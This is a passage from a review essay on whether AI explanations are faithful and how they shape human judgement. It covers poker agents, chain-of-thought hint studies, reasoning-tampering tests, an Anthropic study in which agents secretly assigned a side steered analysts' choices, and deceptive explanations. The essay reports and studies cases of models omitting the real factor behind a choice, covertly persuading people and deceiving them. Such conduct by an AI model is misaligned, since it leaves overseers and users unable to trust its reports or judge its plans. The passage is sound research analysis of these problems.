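| The action contradicts the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The agents nearly always did what they had announced, but their decisions followed less reliably from their stated reasons. When Claude Haiku broke the rule, it played more cautiously than the rule required in 99.5 per cent of cases. An agent that was merely bad at comparing numbers would have erred in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without reconsidering the strength of its cards, these errors fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions in a new set of games.

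One part of a rationale can be unfaithful while another part is informative. In one hand, the agent put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under its rule, those figures meant it should raise, but it decided to call. It added that raising wasn't justified because its hand was only marginal against several opponents. That comment is probably closer to the real reason than the rule is. A reader who saw only the figures and the rule would misunderstand how the agent chose, but the comment would at least show them that it was being cautious.

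The rule can hardly be called the agent's own, since Wang's instructions required the agent to write it out every time. Departing from the rule may even be good poker, because the rule ignores how opponents will respond. The high agreement between decisions and actions is also limited evidence that the agent acted on its stated reasons, because it wrote both in the same reply, a line or two apart. An agent that chose its moves arbitrarily could still get a perfect score by announcing "raise" and then raising.

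Splitting the problem in two also helps to interpret an earlier result. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Minhua Lin and colleagues (2026) identified a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their decisions in the same game. Wang concludes that the gap arises when the agents draw the wrong decision from their own reasoning, and that they then carry out that decision.

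In Wang's study, when a simple program searched the agents' prose for phrases such as "should raise", the decision and the action appeared to conflict in 26 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent when the decision was on its own labelled line. The program had been counting moves that the agent mentioned and then rejected. Contrastive explanations always mention a rejected option, so a crude test would be especially likely to misread them.

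### Hints in exam questions

Much of the research on faithfulness uses multiple-choice questions with one right answer, so the model has no plans to choose between and no objectives to trade off. These studies usually test the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, rather than an explanation written for a user afterwards. The results are evidence about whether models report what influences them, but only indirect evidence about how well they compare options.

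*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted the chain of thought as faithful if it mentioned the hint. They found that it often didn't, and concluded that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model for bad behaviour but that nobody should rely on it alone.

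Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this pattern with three small models. At least 80 per cent of the explanations failed the test, and nearly all failed when the hint was less obvious, such as black squares marking the suggested answer. But Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's calculations involve a huge number of small influences, and any readable account has to leave most of them out.

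They support this with several experiments on explanations that never mentioned the hint:

- **Deleting the reasoning.** They replaced the chain of thought with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one setting in 60 per cent, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers.
- **Asking again.** They generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, this was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. With the less obvious hints it hardly rose at all.
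- **Swapping the reasoning.** They took the reasoning that a model had written with the hint and attached it to the question without the hint. With the professor hint, this measurably shifted the small models' answers on every set of questions, so the reasoning was carrying some of the hint's influence without naming it.

The swapping experiment is the most convincing. It suggests that the chain of thought helped change the answer and wasn't just made up after the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a related possibility, that a hint acts as a slight bias which builds up over many sentences. The researchers look for this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the answers begin to shift. If the bias does build up this way, there may be no single false sentence for a reader to catch.

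Asking again is weaker evidence. If only 5 per cent of explanations mention the hint, a batch of 16 has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one mention, but a nurse hears only one explanation. The result also depends on a language model that judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed more than two-thirds of the real ones. A few false alarms could make a batch look better than it was, although they wouldn't alone explain why the numbers rose so much more for the professor hint.

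Results on these tests vary with the type of hint and the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 35.5 to 79.4 per cent depending on the type of hint. For sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with someone else's opinion, one scoring method gave 53.9 per cent and another 97.3 per cent. Because scores for the same answers can differ this much, a single figure for how faithful language models are doesn't mean much.

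*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with complex ones that a model has to work out. All 11 models sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, though some did so far more than others. With one clear exception, they seldom did this with complex hints. When a model has to write out its working to use a piece of information, it can't easily hide that use.

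Sponsorship and wealth are much more like the simple hints. "This airline is a sponsor" takes no working out, and it can influence a model's choice without being mentioned, whereas adding up minutes, collisions and private areas for three routes takes several steps. If the pattern carries over to plans, a language-model agent might report its calculations fairly well but leave out a simple preference for one option, which is the more worrying omission. None of these experiments tested that directly.

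### Tampering with the reasoning

In *Project Ariadne*, the researcher leaves the question alone and alters the reasoning. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, had an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer a question step by step. He then replaced its first step with one that contradicted it and had the agent carry on from there. A second language model rated the similarity S between the old and new answers from 0 to 1, which gives

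faithfulness score = 1 − S

The score is near 0 if the answer stays the same even though its first step now means the opposite. Khanzadeh counts the case as a violation if the alteration was substantial and the similarity is above a set threshold.

| Type of question | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

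Khanzadeh calls the agent's reasoning "Reasoning Theater", a performance with little influence on the answer. In one example, he made the agent start from the premise that humans aren't causing global warming, and its final answer was almost identical to the original.

Khanzadeh mentions a more charitable explanation. The agent often noticed the planted contradiction in a later step and went back to what it knew. A person who found a false statement in their own notes would do the same, and that wouldn't make the notes a sham. The test can't distinguish an agent that ignores its reasoning from one that corrects it unless somebody reads the later steps. An agent choosing between routes might also recover from an error planted in its notes by looking at the map again, so changing the map would be a fairer test.

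The numbers are also questionable. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports only 30 audits, with an overall violation rate of 76.7 per cent (23 out of 30). No division of 30 audits into three groups can produce rates of 92, 96 and 20 per cent, so it's unclear how many cases each rate is based on. He tested one agent with one kind of alteration, always at the first step. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects is still plausible, since a model can recall that humans are warming the planet but has to calculate a sum. Choosing between unfamiliar plans from a list of figures is probably closer to calculation than to recall.

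### What to make of a stated reason

Khanzadeh and others think that a model's account of its reasons is poor evidence of what caused its choice. This view is supported by the hint experiments and by the travel studies, where models acted on sponsorship or wealth and often didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that these accounts still contain information and that researchers can test how much. They argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

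Much of this dispute is about what an explanation is for. If an engineer wants to know whether the written reasoning influences the answer at all, Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission of a hint is very weak evidence. But a traveller who asks why the agent chose one flight over another needs to know which factor decided it. In the hint experiments, that factor was usually the hint, because researchers count only cases where the answer switched to the hinted one. An explanation that omits the deciding factor doesn't answer the traveller's question, whether it is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

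A next experiment could test contrastive explanations directly. Suppose an agent says it took route A because the short corridor on route B risks collisions. The researcher lowers the expected collisions on B from 0.5 to 0.1, the same as on A, and runs the choice again. If the agent now takes B, the result supports its stated reason. If it still takes A and explains that B crosses more private areas, then collisions weren't decisive, although either reason might have been enough on its own for it to choose A. None of the studies above tested an agent's own answers to "why this rather than that?" in this way.

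An agent could run the test before it answers. It would repeat the choice several times without the collision figures, and if it usually took the short corridor, it could tell the nurse, "Without the risk of collisions, I would have gone the short way." That explanation would be based on an experiment rather than the model's description of itself. The test would take a few extra runs for each factor, and someone would still have to choose which factors to test. A booking company could do the same with its sponsorship instruction, but it has little reason to tell customers that the agent would otherwise have recommended the cheaper flight.

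## Whether these explanations help users judge plans or only persuade them

A robot could accurately name the factor that decided its route and still leave a nurse no better at telling a good route from a bad one. She might find the explanation clear and accept a bad route. Many studies measure only how clear people find an explanation or how often they accept the plan, and neither result shows that they judged the plan well.

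### Feeling informed, agreeing and being right

Researchers usually measure whether people feel informed by asking them to rate statements such as "I understand why the system did this". They measure agreement by counting how often people accept the system's plan. Measuring whether people judge plans correctly takes more work, because researchers must know which plan is best for the user and include cases where the system proposes a worse one. People rely on a system appropriately when they avoid both *overreliance*, which is accepting its plan when it is wrong, and *underreliance*, which is rejecting its plan when it is right.

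Suppose a nurse reviews 100 of the hospital robot's routes. Sixty are good, and 40 are bad because the robot's map is out of date. In this invented example, one kind of explanation gives only the advantages of the chosen route, and another adds its disadvantages and the age of the map:

| | Good routes accepted (of 60) | Bad routes accepted (of 40) | All routes accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
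| No explanation | 42 | 16 | 58 | 66 |
| Advantages only | 54 | 34 | 88 | 60 |
| Disadvantages and age of map added | 54 | 8 | 62 | 86 |

A correct decision here means accepting a good route or rejecting a bad one. With the one-sided explanation, the nurse accepts 88 routes instead of 58 but makes six fewer correct decisions. The nurse rejects 10 per cent of the good routes, down from 30 per cent (underreliance), but accepts 85 per cent of the bad ones, up from 40 per cent (overreliance).

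The same explanation would look helpful if the robot made fewer mistakes. If 90 of 100 routes were good and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation would raise the nurse's correct decisions from 69 to 82.5 on average. An explanation that only persuades people can therefore improve results when the system is usually right, but it also leads them to accept more of the bad plans they are there to catch. This is why it mattered that half the robot's routes were wrong for the participant in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues.

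Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes research that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026, with 3,132 participants in five experiments. People answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. This group was far less likely to admit not knowing, and their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiments could measure overreliance but not whether people would also have rejected good advice.

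A user can also agree with a plan but disagree with the reasons for it. A nurse who cares mostly about privacy would prefer route A to route B, because A crosses one fewer private area. But the robot chose A to avoid collisions, and she would want C if she knew of it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two kinds of agreement. It gave participants three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas, all built from a profile of the participant's own values. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants chose which adviser they would rather ask, then which they would consult on new tasks, let draft a message, or let act for them. For that last choice, shared reasons seem the better guide, because an adviser that made the right decision for the wrong reasons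 may decide differently next time.

### An agent that took sides at random

Many choices between plans have no right answer to score people against. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, point out that the usual measures of reliance assume a right answer exists. They therefore asked how much an agent's preference determines an expert's choice when both options are reasonable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the results on 27 October 2026 and summarized them in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

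The participants were 50 analysts who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. In the study's scenario, a fictional farming cooperative offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service had improved productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. The analysts used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

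The analysis involved four choices of method. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

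Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent on each:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally | 90% |
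| How to compare farms | Adjust their levels of productivity | Compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, the analysts' choices matched the coin flips 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. When the agent switched to favouring an option, the share of analysts choosing it rose by 72 percentage points, from about 14 to about 86 per cent. If nobody reacted against the agent, its preference determined about 72 per cent of the choices, and the remaining 28 per cent split evenly between the two options.

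Some analysts had already taken a position before the agent argued for its side. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 60 per cent switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. Allowing for analysts who changed their minds for other reasons, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

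Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately but explained poorly how they had made them. In their explanations, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half of those surveyed rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's side had been fixed in advance, and that analysts who had always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

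These rationales came from people, and they had the same fault as the travel agents' recommendations. They gave respectable reasons but left out something that had decided the choice. This is a problem for any study that asks users whether an explanation influenced them, and for a hospital that treats a nurse's approval as a second opinion. If she repeats the robot's argument in her own report, a manager may think that two separate judgements agree.

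### From the method to the recommendation

A coin flip also determined whether the agent favoured extending or ending the service, but the agent's influence on this choice was weaker. When it favoured extension, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended extending the service, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending it. The main analysis puts the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid reports that this was a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.14. The effect on how often analysts' recommendations conflicted with their own estimates was also not significant (23 points, p = 0.110).

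By that stage the analysts had their own estimate and a threshold from the board, so there was less for the agent to argue about. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone, compared with the 61 per cent they would have got right by always guessing the more common recommendation.

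Users could easily check an explanation's final comparison between plans without questioning the assumptions behind it. A nurse might look carefully at a robot's reasons for choosing plan A over plan B and never ask how it decided what counts as a private area or which hours of traffic to use for its collision figures. If the robot had made those choices earlier and given a reasonable one-sentence justification for each, she would find little to disagree with in the final calculation.

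### How much to read into the 86 per cent

The agents in this experiment argued harder than an ordinary assistant would, because the researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to make the effect large enough to measure. The researchers warn that influence in everyday work may be weaker. They tested one task with one model. KIberblick lists further limits: the data were synthetic, the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The team also registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

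In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Lasser suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the agent's bias matches their own. If so, a nurse deciding about a patient's privacy might be harder to influence than an analyst was when weighting imaginary farms. But IT之家 reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the influence. With 50 people, the study could have detected only large differences of this kind.

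TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's judgement. That is a fair defence of each individual analyst, since nobody chose a bad method, but it is less convincing for the group. The agent could make a sound case for either option, and most analysts would apparently have chosen the other one if the coin had landed differently. An analyst who had weighed both cases would have been harder to persuade with only one of them.

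The experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its other advantages. The agent was writing the code, so going along with it saved effort, and it usually spoke first. A comparison with agents that favoured an option without arguing for it would show how much the reasons contributed. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

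Ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that in a check without any assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Unlike random preferences, a shared default would push different analysts in the same direction. Several hospitals could then arrive at the same routing policy and take their agreement as evidence that it was right.

None of this shows that the analysts would have done better alone. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes compared with 65. But they had less experience on average, so Mediafax rightly cautions against crediting the whole difference to the agent.

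### True reasons on one side only

Suppose two robots have to choose between routes A and C. One tells a nurse, "Route A gets the medicine there six minutes sooner, with no extra risk of collisions." The other tells her, "Route C keeps me out of every private area, with no extra risk of collisions." Both statements are true and mention only objectives in the planner's cost function. A nurse who heard only one of them would probably choose the route it described.

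The agents in Anthropic's experiment argued in much the same way. KIberblick quotes the researchers, who described the agents' influence as "making the case for only one option". The agents rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

Adding the main disadvantage would take only a few words: "Route A gets the medicine there six minutes sooner, but it goes through one private area." Sukkerd and colleagues' template always includes the main disadvantage. A language-model agent has to be told to include it, and nobody has shown that doing so would have lowered the 86 per cent. An agent could mention a disadvantage and then dismiss it in the same sentence.

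Leaving users to ask for the case against a plan seems unreliable. For 39 per cent of the choices in the experiment, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A system that explains its choice only when the user names an alternative would have given no explanation in those cases, even though the analysts were professionals who knew that other methods existed.

Turner suggests writing standing instructions that make the agent state its choices of method and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. KIberblick recommends recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which a person checked. For the robot, such a record would show whether anyone had considered C.

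### Explanations of false answers

Explanations can do more harm when they support a false answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a pre-registered online experiment with 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. The experiment compared AI systems that classified information honestly or deceptively, with and without explanations. Deceptive classifications were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

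The first result is a reason not to treat an explanation as a safeguard in itself. Without a reason, "take the long corridor" might prompt a nurse to check the plan, but a false reason can make checking seem unnecessary.

A plausible reason for the second, more surprising result is that a deceptive explanation can include whatever sounds best, while an honest one is limited to the facts, which may be complicated or support different conclusions. False corrections have the same advantage in model reconciliation.

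The experiment concerned beliefs about facts. A route isn't true or false, but the claims used to justify it can be, and a false claim that the short corridor is closed could mislead a nurse as easily as any other false claim.

### Starting from the answer the user would have given

A contrastive explanation can compare the chosen plan with an alternative, or foil, that the planner finds or the user names. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, have the system predict the answer a person would probably give and explain how its own answer differs. They compare this with a "unilateral" explanation, which justifies the system's answer without regard to what the person was thinking.

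For the hospital robot, the two might sound like this:

> **Unilateral:** I took the long corridor because it has few expected collisions.

> **Contrastive:** You might expect me to take the short corridor, since it's five minutes quicker. At this time of day it is full of trolleys, and I would hit something on about every second trip.

The second version identifies the belief that probably led the nurse to a different answer, so she can correct either her belief or the robot. She also learns something she can use when the robot isn't there.

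In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' own decision-making skills more than unilateral ones did, without making their decisions less accurate when they had the AI's help. This is a stronger result than a rise in trust, because people can't get better at deciding alone just by agreeing with an AI. COGLE's explanations, by comparison, taught people little about judging later missions. But the two systems explained very different tasks, so the contrastive format may not be the reason the results differed.

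This approach depends on correctly predicting which alternative the user has in mind. A nurse who had been thinking of C would learn nothing useful from a comparison with B, and might feel that the robot was correcting a mistake she hadn't made. Winikoff suspected that a wrongly guessed foil spoiled one of the pancake robot's explanations. A robot could reduce the risk by asking which route she expected, though this would take a few more seconds. The prediction could also be misused, since a system that can anticipate a user's objection can choose its arguments to counter it.

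### Evidence for and against every option

Miller, whose survey did much to establish contrastive explanation in AI, later argued that systems should often stop defending a recommendation. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that a recommendation followed by a justification gives people little reason to think for themselves, so they tend to accept or dismiss it without examining the evidence. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which lets people consider the options and gives evidence for and against each one, but doesn't have to recommend any.

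For the three routes, it might produce this:

| Route | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A | Few collisions, six minutes quicker than C | Five minutes slower than B, enters one private area |
| B | Quickest, at 7 minutes | A collision on about every second trip, enters two private areas |
| C | Few collisions, enters no private area | Slowest, at 18 minutes |

The table takes every entry from the planner's figures but omits the weights. A nurse can see that choosing C means taking six minutes to avoid one private area. She can decide whether that is worth it before she learns what the robot would do, whereas the usual explanation gives her a judgement the robot has already made.

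In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a program that calculated how strongly each piece of evidence counted for or against a hypothesis the person was considering. People who used it made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received either a recommendation or an explanation without one. However, underreliance, where people reject what would have been good advice, was slightly higher than with a recommendation, as one would expect when the AI's answer is hidden. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful it is to follow bad advice or miss good advice.

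The main practical objection to asking users to compare plans is the time and effort it takes. A nurse who has to compare three routes every time the robot sets off may save little time over carrying the medicine herself. Most deliveries are routine, and a planner is meant to spare people such decisions. Anthropic's researchers make similar suggestions for their agents, such as giving the strongest argument for each option, but they also advise organisations to decide which choices need independent human judgement and to set aside time for those.

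For the robot, that choice is the weighting. Hospital managers, nurses and patients could look at the evidence for A, B and C once and decide how much delay a private area is worth. The robot could then plan on its own and consult them only when a route depended on a question they hadn't settled. This would take an hour or two in a meeting instead of a minute on every trip.

A balanced table can still be unfair, because someone chooses which routes and objectives appear in it. The number of entries under "for" may also impress people more than their importance. An agent that prefers one route could describe it more vividly than the others. Evaluative AI removes the recommendation but leaves the designer to decide most of what to include, so the tests for omitted alternatives still apply.

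### Before or after the user decides

A robot can give a nurse its reasons before she has formed a view, after she has stated one, or after she has decided. Early reasons can help her compare the plans, which is why COGLE's designers wished they had given theirs sooner. But she may also accept early reasons instead of comparing the plans herself. In 77 per cent of the choices in Anthropic's experiment, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first figure or proposal they hear.

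Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they relied on an AI's advice. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose a design by user ratings would therefore tend to pick one that let users make more mistakes.

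Stating a view first gives analysts only partial protection, since 60 per cent of those who did so changed sides when the agent disagreed. The agent's assigned side would have matched their own about half the time, so roughly three-quarters of them would still have finished on its side, compared with 86 per cent across all choices. That small difference may have another cause, because these analysts chose to state a view first and may already have been more certain.

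A nurse also needs information to base her view on. If the robot asks her to pick a route before she knows about the trolleys, she will pick the short corridor, and the robot will then have to talk her out of it. It could instead show her the minutes, collisions and private areas for all three routes, ask which she would take, and only then give its own choice and reasons. If they disagree, the robot can explain that difference. It can still mention the route's disadvantages when they agree, since both may be relying on the same outdated map.
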